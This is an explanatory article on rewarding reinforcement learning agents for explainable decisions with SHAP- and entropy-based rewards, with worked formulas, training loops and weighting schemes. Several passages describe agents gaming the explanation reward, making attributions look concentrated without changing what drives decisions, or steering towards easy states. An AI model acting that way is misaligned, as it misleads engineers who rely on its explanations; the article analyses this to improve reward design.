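# Rewarding reinforcement learning agents for explainable decisions: SHAP-based and entropy-based rewards

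## What does it mean to reward an agent for explainable decisions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. The reward normally measures only how well the agent does its job. A few researchers add a second reward, which they compute during training from an explanation of the agent's decisions. They hope to get an agent that people can understand and therefore trust. Only a handful of small studies have tested the idea directly, mostly in simulated mobile networks.

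One of these, *Explanation-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy 6G RAN Slicing* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and Mangues-Bafalluy, 2023), trains agents to divide the capacity of a simulated base station among three services: urgent traffic, mobile broadband and large numbers of connected machines. The station has 100 blocks of radio capacity, and the services tolerate delays of 10, 40 and 20 milliseconds. An agent earns reward for an allocation that keeps delay low, and a little more when an explanation of its decisions attributes most of the influence to a few inputs, for example a lot to traffic volume and hardly any to signal quality.

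The agent receives a task reward for doing its job and an explanation reward for making its decisions explainable. The composite reward is their sum, with a weight μ that sets how much the explanation counts. Rezazadeh and colleagues base the task reward on the gap between the capacity an agent allocates and the capacity its traffic needs, as a stand-in for delay. *Explainable AI in 6G O-RAN* (2023), a survey of explanation methods for open radio networks, describes the same scheme and gives the inverse of the delay as an example of a task reward.

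### States, actions and Q-values

At each step the agent observes a state, a list of numbers, called features, that describe its situation. In the base-station study, each service has its own agent, and the state has three features: the average signal quality of the service's users, the traffic they generate, and the capacity the other agents have left over. The agent responds with an action, which in this study is one of eleven numbers of blocks, from 0 to 100 in multiples of ten. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number.

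The agent's objective is a large return, meaning the sum of all rewards still to come, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Rezazadeh and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37 per cent of the same reward now.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It may name one action for each state, or it may give every action a probability. Many agents arrive at a policy by way of Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Once the estimates are good, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest one. A deep Q-network is a neural network that takes in a state and puts out these estimates. After a step with reward r and next state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

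y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the best next action a′.

An explanation reward affects learning through this formula. Suppose the task reward for a step is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the best next action has a Q-value of 10. The target is then 10.9. An explanation reward worth 0.5 raises it to 11.4, and over many such updates the agent comes to rate the action that earned the reward more highly. Its Q-values now estimate future composite reward rather than task reward alone.

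A deep Q-network can learn from stored records of its past steps. The agent saves the state, action, reward and next state of each step in a replay buffer, and training draws batches from it. In the base-station study, the buffer holds 20,000 records and each batch has 32. The researchers can also use these batches as a source of recent decisions to explain.

Other agents adjust their policy directly, without first ranking actions by Q-value. In *Explanation-Guided Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Joint Resource Allocation and Scheduling*, Adeogun (2026) trained such agents for small radio networks in a simulated factory and gave them the same kind of explanation reward.

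### Shapley values and SHAP

The explanations in these studies are lists of attributions. An attribution is a number that gives one input feature's contribution to one output of a model. Features work together, so it isn't obvious how to divide the credit for a joint effect. Economists had faced the same problem in dividing credit among people. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published the usual solution in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as their "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

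*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2. The parties join a coalition one at a time. No party has a majority alone, but any two do, so the second party to join always gives the coalition its majority, whatever that party's size. Each party joins second in two of the six possible orders. All three therefore have a Shapley value of 1/3, and the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as each party with 49.

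A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins those already there, taken over all the orders in which the players could arrive. Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the payoff that meets four fairness conditions. The shares must add up to the whole payoff. Players who add the same amount to every coalition must get the same share, and a player who never adds anything must get nothing. If two games are combined by adding their payoffs, each player's share must be the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

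To explain a model, one treats the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. Take a model with two features,

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂,

and the input (1, 1), for which the output is 4. The calculation also needs a baseline, the values that stand in for a feature while it is absent. Let it be (0, 0), where the output is 0.

| Order of arrival | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
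|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 2 | f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 2 |
| x₂, then x₁ | f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 3 | f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The two values sum to 4, the difference between the output and the baseline output. Each value is what the feature adds by itself (2 and 1) plus half of the joint term x₁x₂.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this idea into SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They added a way to handle missing features and faster ways to estimate Shapley values, both of which matter for training an agent. A neural network cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP replaces the output for a partial set of features with the average output expected given the features that are present. An exact calculation has to consider every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles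 with each feature. Three features have 8 subsets, while the 13 features that Adeogun's agents observe, with four devices in each network, have 8,192. Lundberg and Lee showed that a suitably weighted linear regression recovers the Shapley values, and that a sample of subsets is enough for a good approximation. They also gave a faster method for neural networks that passes contributions backwards through the layers.

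In practice, the SHAP software package, which grew out of this work, computes the average over absent features from background data, a sample of inputs that the user supplies. According to its documentation, the program replaces a "missing" feature with the values that feature takes in the background data and records the change in the output. If the background data are all zeros, a missing feature becomes zero, as in the example above.

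The choice of background data can reverse an explanation. If the model and the input (1, 1) stay the same but the background data consist of two points, (0, 0) and (1, 0), the Shapley values become 1.25 for x₁ and 1.75 for x₂, so the feature that came second now leads. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions of this kind and ask researchers to report theirs. Reporting them matters more when an agent's reward depends on attributions, because the background data then help determine what the agent learns. Background data are also one source of doubt about SHAP's reliability, since the software uses them to fill in absent features without regard to the ones present and can produce states that never occur.

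The choice of which output to explain also matters. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses a small grid world where each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and the best move from every square is north. The Q-value of going north is 9 in the row next to the goal and 8 in the row behind it. In the back row, the Shapley value of the agent's row for that Q-value is −0.5, because knowing the row lowers the forecast from 8.5 to 8. Yet the row doesn't affect the agent's choice, since it goes north from either row. Attributions for a Q-value therefore explain the agent's forecast, and explaining its choice requires attributions for its policy. Neither kind of attribution shows which features the agent needs to perform well, so Beechey and colleagues devised a separate calculation for that.

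### Shannon entropy

A reward has to be a single number, so the researchers need a way to boil a list of attributions down to one. They use entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced to the study of communication: Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, is the founding paper of information theory. For shares p₁, …, pₙ that sum to one, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

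Entropy is zero when one share is 1 and the rest are 0, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all n shares are equal. With natural logarithms, two shares of 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33.

Shannon developed his entropy formula for the probabilities of messages. Attributions are not probabilities, but one can convert them into shares and apply the same formula to get the attribution entropy. Dividing the values 2.5 and 1.5 from the first example by their sum gives shares of 0.625 and 0.375, with an entropy of 0.66, close to the maximum for two features. (The published reward uses an exponential formula for the shares and increases as the entropy falls.) Low attribution entropy means that a few features dominate, regardless of which ones, so an agent that looks only at traffic can score the same as one that looks only at signal quality. Applying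 the formula to the agent's probabilities over actions gives the policy entropy, a different quantity that is low when the agent is nearly sure to take one action.

### Explaining a finished agent, and explaining during training

Most work on explaining reinforcement learning does not change how agents are trained. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and uses the common division between post-hoc and intrinsic explanations. Post-hoc methods explain a policy after training, without changing it. Intrinsic explanations come from a policy designed to be readable by people, such as a set of rules or a decision tree. Applying SHAP to a trained agent is post-hoc. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods in the field seldom use attributions to assist training.

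An explanation reward uses explanations to shape the agent during training, and it fits awkwardly into Saulières's scheme. Rezazadeh and colleagues call their approach intrinsically interpretable, but their trained agent is still a neural network, with two layers of 24 neurons. An engineer who wants to know why it gave a service 30 blocks still has to run SHAP on it.

The idea resembles explanation-guided learning, which researchers developed earlier, mainly for classifiers of images and text. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) lists two possible aims for it, a more interpretable model and a better-performing one, and writes the training objective as a sum of three terms. The first penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises explanations that differ from a "right" explanation supplied by a human annotator, and the third penalises explanations that lack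 a generally desirable property, such as being easy to interpret. A reward for low attribution entropy resembles only the third term, because nobody tells the base-station agent which features should matter.

Researchers give three reasons for bringing explanations into training, and they emphasize trust most. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call the lack of explainability the main bottleneck to using deep reinforcement learning outside simulation, and Adeogun says the same about radio networks. Another reason is regulation. Rezazadeh and colleagues cite the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and more recent papers on explanation-guided learning cite the transparency requirements that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems. However, the researchers themselves infer a preference for decisions that rest on few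 inputs from this duty of transparency. That inference needs an argument, because a decision that should depend on six inputs does not become more transparent by depending on one.

The remaining reason is faster or better learning. Rezazadeh and colleagues argue that sparse rewards and opaque networks make it hard for an agent to learn which actions suit which states, and that attributions can steer it to the relevant features. They report that one of their three agents converged faster with the explanation reward. Unlike with the other two reasons, an experiment can settle whether this one holds without anyone reading an explanation.

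Applying SHAP to a finished agent doesn't change the agent, though a poor explanation may mislead the engineer. An explanation reward makes SHAP's output part of training. *SliceOps* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that builds the scheme into a system for running network services, describes a feedback loop in which the explainer's scores go back to the optimiser that trains the model. The agent can then earn more reward by changing its explanation. It may do so by relying on fewer features, as the designers intend. It may also drift towards a network whose attributions look more concentrated while its decisions depend on the same features as before. The explanation would then be less faithful, meaning that it matches less closely what actually drives the decision.

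Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found that explanations improved more than behaviour in image classifiers. They planted shortcuts in pictures of clothing, such as a coloured square in the corner that went with a particular label, and then trained models with several kinds of explanation guidance. Methods that acted directly on the attributions raised the measured share of importance on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Methods that used the garment's outline to alter the training pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These were supervised models, and the guidance told them which part of each picture was the garment, so the figures do not carry over to reinforcement learning. The concern that explanations can improve more than behaviour still applies there.

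It could happen in a deep Q-network as follows. Suppose the function f from the earlier example is the Q-value of the agent's preferred action, and add 10x₁ to the Q-values of all its actions. The ranking of the actions stays the same in every state, so the agent behaves as before. But the attributions for the preferred action go from 2.5 and 1.5 to 12.5 and 1.5, and their entropy falls from 0.66 to 0.34. Ordinary training tends to correct such a large change, because the inflated Q-values no longer match the returns that the agent receives. It corrects small distortions less strongly, and a large weight μ makes those more worthwhile.

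## How is a reward computed from SHAP values and entropy?

The explanation reward in the base-station study comes from a batch of past decisions. At each training step, Rezazadeh and colleagues' program draws 32 records from the replay buffer and runs SHAP on them, which gives each record three attributions, one for each feature of the state. The program turns each record's attributions into shares and computes the entropy of those shares. It then takes the largest entropy in the batch, inverts it, multiplies it by the weight μ and adds the result to the task reward of the next step.

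### From attributions to a reward

The shares come from softmax, a function that raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. If αᵢₖ is the SHAP value of feature i in record k, and there are n features, the share of that feature is

pᵢₖ = exp(|αᵢₖ|) / [exp(|α₁ₖ|) + … + exp(|αₙₖ|)].

The bars mean that only the size of an attribution counts. A feature that lowers the allocation by three blocks gets the same share as one that raises it by three. The attribution entropy of record k, written Hₖ, is the Shannon entropy of these shares, and the explanation reward at step t is one divided by the largest entropy in the batch:

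R(t) = 1 / max Hₖ.

The composite reward combines the current task reward r(t) with the explanation reward from the step before:

c(t) = r(t) + μR(t − 1).

The table below shows the calculation for four records, using natural logarithms. The last column gives the explanation reward each record would produce if its entropy were the largest in its batch.

| SHAP values | Shares | Entropy | Explanation reward |
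|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 3.0, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.875, 0.072, 0.053 | 0.46 | 2.16 |
| 6.0, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.993, 0.004, 0.003 | 0.05 | 21.3 |

With three features, the reward is lowest, at 0.91, when the features have equal shares. It has no upper limit and rises steeply as the entropy approaches zero. For example, doubling the largest SHAP value from 3 to 6 multiplies the reward by almost ten.

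In the record with values 1, 0 and 0, only one feature contributed anything, but softmax still gives the other two about a fifth of the total each, because e to the power of zero is 1. Dividing each SHAP value by their sum would give shares of 1, 0 and 0, which have an entropy of zero and would cause a division by zero in the reward. Softmax prevents this, but it makes the reward depend on the magnitude of the SHAP values as well as their relative sizes, so a change of units can alter it.

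*Explainable AI in 6G O-RAN*, a survey Chergui co-wrote, uses attribution entropy to measure how ambiguous an explanation is. It suggests a slightly different calculation, dividing each attribution by the value of its feature before applying softmax. The shares then also depend on the units of the inputs. If a traffic reading of 5 megabits has an attribution of 3, the input to softmax is 0.6. Recording the same traffic as 5,000 kilobits changes that input to 0.0006, which makes traffic look almost irrelevant. For models with very many features, the survey proposes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the shares are from a uniform distribution.

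Rezazadeh and colleagues don't report the value of μ or the base of the logarithm. Base 2 would make every explanation reward about 31 per cent smaller than natural logarithms would, though a larger μ could offset this. Without these two numbers, readers can't work out how much the explanation counted. It could have counted for a lot, because an allocation within the acceptable range earns a task reward of at most 0.25. If μ were 1, a rise in the explanation reward from 0.91 to 2.16 would add 1.25, five times that maximum.

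### The training loop

Each agent is a double deep Q-network. It keeps a second copy of its main network, called the target network, which changes slowly and helps compute the learning targets. One pass through the training loop goes as follows.

1. The agent observes the state and chooses a number of blocks. During an initial period it chooses at random, to fill the buffer.
2. The simulator carries out the allocation and returns the next state and the task reward. The program adds μ times the latest explanation reward.
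3. The program stores a record of the step in the replay buffer.
4. It draws a batch of 32 records, runs SHAP on them and computes a new explanation reward.
5. It computes a target y for each record and adjusts the main network to reduce the squared difference between y and Q(s, a).
6. It moves the parameters of the target network, θ̃, a little towards those of the main network, θ, by the rule θ̃ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ̃, where τ is a number between 0 and 1.

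Each explanation reward is included in the composite reward one step late, because the program has no batch to explain until the agent has acted and received its reward.

### One number for the whole batch

The program computes the explanation reward attached to an action before the agent chooses that action, using records of other decisions, so the reward doesn't measure how explainable that action is. Once the buffer is full, a batch has a 0.16 per cent chance of including any particular record. A very explainable decision at step 500 will most likely have no effect on the reward at step 501.

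Taking the largest entropy in the batch makes the signal coarser still. Suppose 31 records have SHAP values of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.2, like the one above, and the remaining record has three equal values. The explanation reward is 0.91, the same as if all 32 records had equal values. If the program had averaged the entropies before inverting, the reward would have been 2.07. The maximum can be defended as a strict standard, since it prevents an agent from making up for a few diffuse decisions with many concentrated ones. But the agent may need to weigh all three inputs in some states, for example when traffic is heavy, the signal is poor and little capacity remains. A single such record puts the reward at or near its minimum, regardless of the agent's decisions in the rest of the batch.

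A reward that doesn't depend on the action gives a Q-learning agent little to learn from. If the explanation reward stayed at 0.91 throughout training, with μ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, every Q-value would rise by about 0.91/(1 − 0.99) = 91 and the ranking of the actions would stay the same. In practice, the reward fluctuates from batch to batch, which adds noise to the targets, and it drifts as the network changes. The agent's actions do eventually affect the reward, because they determine which states enter the buffer, but this effect is weaker and slower than that of an allocation on delay.

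The agent also can't use the reward to calculate how its network's parameters affect the explanation. A program that includes attribution entropy in the loss function can calculate how each parameter affects the entropy and adjust the parameters to reduce it, but a reward gives the agent only a number. The update in step 5 changes the Q-values of the actions that came with high rewards. This makes the attributions more concentrated only by chance or if the two changes happen to be correlated. Rezazadeh and colleagues report lower delays with the explanation reward, but their formula makes it hard to credit the improvement to the agent learning which of its decisions were explainable. Basing each record's reward on its own entropy would at least have connected the reward to the decision.

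### Where the explanation reward enters learning

The published algorithm doesn't make clear how the explanation reward enters the target y. In step 2 the agent observes the sum r(t) + μR(t − 1), but in step 3 the program stores a record containing the symbol r(t), which elsewhere in the paper stands for the task reward alone. The algorithm also doesn't give the formula for y.

The text describes the composite reward as the one "fed back to the DRL agent", so the program probably stores the sum, and the printed symbol is a mistake. Each record would then keep the explanation reward computed when it was stored. A batch drawn much later can include explanation rewards from thousands of steps ago, which are no longer valid because they describe the attributions of a network that training has since changed. The task reward in an old record remains valid because the simulator would still respond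 to the same allocation in the same way.

Alternatively, the program might store the task reward and add the new explanation reward when it computes the targets. The printed order of steps would allow this, since the explanation reward is calculated just before the targets. The explanation reward would then always be up to date, but all 32 targets would rise by the same amount, so the batch would contain no information about which decisions were more explainable.

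If the paper's notation is followed exactly, the explanation reward never enters the buffer or the targets. Training would then be ordinary deep Q-learning, with the explanation reward computed but unused, and any difference from the baseline agent would come from chance. The researchers presumably implemented something else, but anyone reproducing the study has to choose between versions that learn differently.

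### What the SHAP values describe

The reward also depends on which output SHAP explains. Rezazadeh and colleagues say their plots explain the agent's action, which is the number of blocks it allocates. But the plotted outputs are 7.004 blocks early in training and 14.269 after 500 episodes, and the agent can only allocate multiples of ten. The explainer may have worked on an average or smoothed version of the decision. They do not specify whether the reward uses the same output. Attributions measured in blocks can differ greatly in size from those measured in units of future reward, and because softmax is sensitive to size, the reward would differ too.

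The background data add some randomness to the reward. In *SliceOps*, Rezazadeh and colleagues found that the SHAP values, and even the ranking of the features, varied with the random sample used as background data, though they varied less with larger samples. If a program draws a small new sample at each training step, the explanation reward can change even when the agent and the batch stay the same. Because the reward depends on the least concentrated record, sampling error in a single record is enough to lower it.

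### Changing one feature at a time

*SliceOps* also gives a description of how the explainer obtains SHAP values that does not match the Shapley calculation. The explainer changes one feature while it holds the others at baseline values such as zero, and records how far the output moves from the baseline output. For the function from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), this gives

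f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 2 for x₁, and f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1 for x₂.

These add up to 3, while the output rose by 4. The missing 1 is the joint term x₁x₂, which is zero when either feature is at its baseline. The Shapley values, 2.5 and 1.5, divide it equally. Lundberg and Lee require attributions to add up to the change in output, a property they call local accuracy. Changing one feature at a time violates it whenever the joint effects don't cancel out. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) sorts explanation methods by how they remove features and how they summarise the effect, and it lists changing one feature at a time ("include individual") and the Shapley value as separate techniques.

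In this example the shortcut would not change the reward. Softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers, and 2 and 1 are as far apart as 2.5 and 1.5. With three features it can change the reward a great deal. Take

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 4x₁x₂ + 2x₃

at the input (1, 1, 1), again with a baseline of zeros. Changing one feature at a time gives attributions of 0, 0 and 2, because neither x₁ nor x₂ has any effect alone. Their entropy is 0.67 and the explanation reward is 1.50. The Shapley values are 2, 2 and 2, with the maximum entropy of 1.10 and the minimum reward of 0.91. The shortcut thus pays the agent for relying mainly on one feature when its output depends equally on all three.

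The description may be imprecise. Rezazadeh and colleagues cite Lundberg and Lee for SHAP and say the explainer aggregates the contributions "across different perturbations", which could refer to the full calculation. If their program called the standard software, the attributions include joint effects. Including these effects matters particularly for radio allocation, because the value of another block of capacity depends on both the signal quality and the amount of traffic waiting.

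### A variant for factory networks

Adeogun used the same softmax, entropy and inverse for a harder task. Ten radio networks share the factory hall, and each has an agent. At every step, an agent picks one of three frequency bands and two of its network's four devices to transmit, so it has 18 possible actions. Networks on the same band interfere with each other.

The task reward pays a fixed amount for each successful transmission. For a failure it subtracts a penalty, which is larger the closer the device is to missing so many transmissions in a row that the machine it controls would stop working. The reward for the network is the average over its devices. Adeogun then adds the explanation reward without a weight and without a delay:

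c(t) = r(t) + R(t).

Leaving out μ is the same as setting it to 1, but this does not determine the balance between the two parts, because the task reward has its own scaling constants for success and failure. Doubling both constants would have the same effect on the agent's preferences as halving μ. Adeogun gives no values for these constants, so the relative size of the explanation reward is as uncertain here as in the base-station study. The number of features also affects the scale of the explanation reward. With 13 features, equal shares have an entropy of 2.56, so the minimum explanation reward is 0.39 instead of 0.91.

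One of the 13 features is the agent's previous reward. If this means the composite reward, as the notation suggests, then the previous explanation reward feeds into the network that SHAP is explaining. The network could in principle base its choice of frequency band partly on how concentrated its recent attributions were, which would be undesirable.

Adeogun's agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains two neural networks. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates the return to expect from the current state. The advantage A of an action is the amount by which its outcome beat that expectation. If ρ is the new probability of the action divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

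min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A],

where "clip" keeps ρ within a small distance ε of 1. Actions that turned out better than expected become more likely, and the clipping removes the incentive to change the policy by much in a single update.

Here, too, a single explanation reward for many decisions has little effect on training. If every action in a batch receives the same extra amount, the critic learns to predict it, and the advantages hardly change. The explanation reward can steer the actor only to the extent that it varies with the agent's behaviour. The training objective also includes a bonus for high policy entropy, which keeps the agent trying a range of actions. Training therefore pushes Adeogun's agents towards both low attribution entropy and high policy entropy. These aims are compatible because an agent can rely on a single input and still spread its probability over many actions.

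Training is also federated, meaning that the networks learn together without sending raw measurements to each other or to a central server. In Adeogun's version, all agents share the same actor and critic. The attributions in one network therefore reflect what the agents learned in all ten, and a concentrated explanation there may depend on conditions elsewhere in the hall.

### The cost of explaining a changing policy

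Computing SHAP values once, for a trained agent, is usually practical. An explanation reward requires recomputing them throughout training, because each update to the network changes the attributions for the same state. The base-station agents have only eight subsets of features to evaluate, but a batch of 32 records with 100 points of background data would still require 8 × 32 × 100 = 25,600 network evaluations per training step. In *SliceOps*, the median training episode took 16 seconds with the explanation reward and 6 seconds without it.

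With more features, the program has to estimate the SHAP values. By default, according to the SHAP package's documentation, it runs 2,048 evaluations plus twice the number of features for each prediction it explains. For Adeogun's 13 features, that is 2,074 evaluations per prediction, or more than 66,000 for 32 predictions. Methods that use the network's gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input) avoid these repeated evaluations. In a test in *Explainable AI in 6G O-RAN* on predicting a virtual base station's processor use, SHAP took about 2 seconds per round of training, while four gradient-based or similar methods each took between 0.05 and 0.12 seconds.

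*An Explainable AI Framework for Dynamic Resource Management in Vehicular Network Slicing* (2025) proposes estimating Shapley values offline because it considers both exhaustive calculation and random sampling of subsets too slow for communication between vehicles. Its system gets immediate explanations from an attention module, a part of the network that assigns weights to the inputs.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to keep Shapley values up to date while an agent learns. They point out that sampled estimates apply to one state at a time and that the program has to start from scratch whenever the policy changes. Their method, FastSVERL, trains a separate neural network, the Shapley model, to predict the attributions for all of a state's features in a single pass. When the policy changes, the program continues training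 this model.

To train the Shapley model, the program repeatedly picks a state and a random subset C of its features. Let v(C) be the expected output when only the features in C are known, and v(∅) the expected output when none are. The program adjusts the predicted attributions φᵢ to reduce the squared error

[v(C) − v(∅) − (sum of φᵢ over the features in C)]².

The subsets exclude the empty one and the full one, so the attributions may not add up to the whole change in output. A final correction divides any shortfall equally among the features. For the function f, the subsets {x₁} and {x₂} lead to predictions of 2 and 1, the same numbers as changing one feature at a time. These add up to 1 less than the whole change of 4, so each feature gets another 0.5, which gives the Shapley values of 2.5 and 1.5. Beechey and Şimşek prove that with a sufficiently flexible network and perfect training,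 the corrected predictions are exact for any number of features.

The expected outputs v(C) also need estimating, and in the basic method another network learns to predict them from incomplete states. Unlike the standard SHAP software, FastSVERL averages over states that the agent visits and that match the known features, so it avoids feature combinations that never occur. However, these averages also change with the policy.

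Beechey and Şimşek tested whether the explanations stayed accurate while the agent was still learning. They used a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, small enough to calculate the exact Shapley values for comparison. A deep Q-network learned the game while the explanation networks trained alongside it on the same data. With one or two explanation updates per agent update, the error in the attributions jumped when the agent's play improved sharply, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low throughout. These attributions were for the agent's predicted return, not its choice of action.

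Those errors are a problem for an explanation reward because the attributions were least accurate while the policy was changing fastest, which is when a reward most influences what the agent learns. An agent trained on these attributions would gain or lose reward because of mistakes in the Shapley model. Ten or more extra updates per step also use up part of the computation saved, although each update takes little computation compared with thousands of evaluations per prediction.

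The program can also draw one state that matches the known features and use the agent's output there as a rough estimate of v(C), instead of training a network to predict it. Individual estimates are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, this method halved the total training time and matched the accuracy that Beechey and Şimşek obtained with exact values of v(C).

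The method also ran on much larger versions of the game, which had 24 to 36 features. The largest had at least 280 billion states. The Shapley model needed between 700,000 and 800,000 updates for each version, so the number of updates barely grew with the size of the game. Nobody can compute exact Shapley values at that scale to check the predictions. Beechey and Şimşek used the attributions only to explain agents, not as a reward.

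## How can the explanation reward be combined with the task reward?

Designers have to decide how much task performance an agent may give up for a higher explanation reward. Rezazadeh and colleagues make this decision before training by fixing the weight μ. Designers can also change the weight during training, set a minimum explanation score, or keep the two rewards separate. These choices can produce quite different agents from the same two rewards.

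### A fixed weight

With a fixed weight, the agent maximises its return from the composite reward, r + μR. Take a task that ends after a single choice, and suppose the program pays an explanation reward for each decision separately, which the published formula does not do. Action A earns a task reward of 10 and an explanation reward of 0.91, the minimum for three features. Action B earns 9 and 2.16. The agent prefers B when

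9 + 2.16μ > 10 + 0.91μ,

which means when μ is above 1/1.25 = 0.8. Below that point, the explanation reward has no effect on the trained agent's choice. Above it, the agent gives up a tenth of the task reward every time it faces this choice.

The weight μ sets how much task reward the agent will give up for one unit of explanation reward, and it is the same in every state. The agent would switch away from A at a weight of 0.08 if A's lead in task reward were only 0.1, and at a weight of 4 if the lead were 5. Designers therefore can't tell from μ alone how much performance they will lose. They have to train agents with several weights and measure both rewards for each.

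A fixed weight μ is risky with the inverse-entropy formula because the explanation reward has no upper limit. Suppose a third action earns no task reward but has an explanation reward of 21.3, like the most concentrated record in the previous section. It beats A once μ exceeds 0.49. An agent trained with a weight of 0.5 would then abandon its task, even though that weight is too low to make it choose B, which gives up only a modest amount of task reward.

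### A weight that changes during training

Designers can also let the weight depend on how well the agent is doing. Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, did this for simulated robot arms. After each attempt, a model that processes both images and text looks at frames of the attempt and writes a short diagnosis of what went wrong. The program uses the diagnosis, together with a measure of progress towards the goal, to compute an extra reward between −1 and 1 for each step. It multiplies this reward by

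ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P),

where P is an estimate of competence between 0 and 1. P is either a running average of the success rate or the squared share of recent steps that brought the robot closer to its goal, whichever is larger. The weight therefore falls as the robot improves. The program applies it only to steps whose task reward is −1 rather than 1, and because ρ is always below 1, the extra reward can't outweigh the task reward for the same step.

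The system's average success was between 5.3 and 17 per cent higher than that of the best earlier methods, depending on the set of tasks. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the changing weight contributed. The diagnosis describes the robot's behaviour from the outside, and LAGEA doesn't reward the robot for having a policy that is easy to explain.

Gradually reducing the weight of the explanation reward makes sense if the reward is meant to speed up learning, but less so if the designers want the finished agent to rely on few inputs. The incentive to do so disappears before training ends, and further training on the task reward may undo the effect. The designers could instead start with a low weight and raise it once the agent can do its job. The agent would then already be competent when it starts looking for more explainable decisions, but any faults in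 the explanation reward would have the most influence just before deployment.

### A minimum explanation score

A constraint replaces the price with a minimum. Let J be the expected task return of a policy, K its average explanation score and ν the lowest score the designers will accept. The problem is then to

maximise J subject to K ≥ ν.

A common way to solve it is to maximise the Lagrangian,

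J + λ(K − ν),

while adjusting the multiplier λ, which can't be negative. The program raises λ when the score is below ν and lowers it when the score is above. The multiplier has the same role as μ, but training finds its value. The designers only choose ν, which is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the units of the task reward.

Suppose the minimum is 1.3 and the agent chooses repeatedly between A and B. At first λ is zero, so the agent picks A and falls short of the minimum, which raises λ. Once λ passes 0.8, the agent picks B and exceeds the minimum, which lowers λ. As a result, λ stays close to 0.8, and the agent meets the minimum on average by choosing B about 31 per cent of the time, with an average task reward of 9.69. The other 69 per cent of its decisions are as diffuse as before, which may not satisfy an engineer who has to explain one of them.

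Another action, C, has a task reward of 9.4 and an explanation reward of 1.40. If every decision had to meet the minimum, C would be the best choice. But no value of λ in the Lagrangian makes the agent choose it, since C beats A only when λ is above 1.22 and beats B only when λ is below 0.53. Enforcing the minimum on each decision requires a different method, such as removing actions that fall below it from the agent's options.

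Constraints have two further weaknesses. If no policy can reach the minimum explanation score, λ keeps growing until the task reward has little influence. An agent's actions also affect which states it meets, so it can raise its average explanation score by steering towards states where decisions are simple, without changing its decisions in difficult states.

The closest published example concerns supervised models, which learn from labelled data and take no actions. In *Towards Bridging the FL Performance-Explainability Trade-Off*, Roy, Chergui and Verikoukis (2023) trained networks to predict the processor load of three groups of mobile services from traffic, radio quality and antenna use. They simulated federated training across a hundred sites. During training, the program uses softmax to turn attributions into shares, then sets features to zero at random, with larger shares making a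 feature more likely to be chosen. The explanation score is the fraction of predictions within an agreed range that stay there after the features are set to zero. Roy and colleagues set minimum scores of 0.82, 0.83 and 0.85 for the three groups.

Such a score is a count, so a tiny change in the network's parameters usually leaves it the same, and it doesn't indicate how to adjust them. Roy and colleagues therefore train the network with a Lagrangian that contains a smooth approximation of the count, and adjust λ with a second Lagrangian that uses the count itself. The constrained network's scores stayed above 85 per cent, while those of a network without the constraint fell as its training converged. The prediction errors of the two networks followed similar curves.

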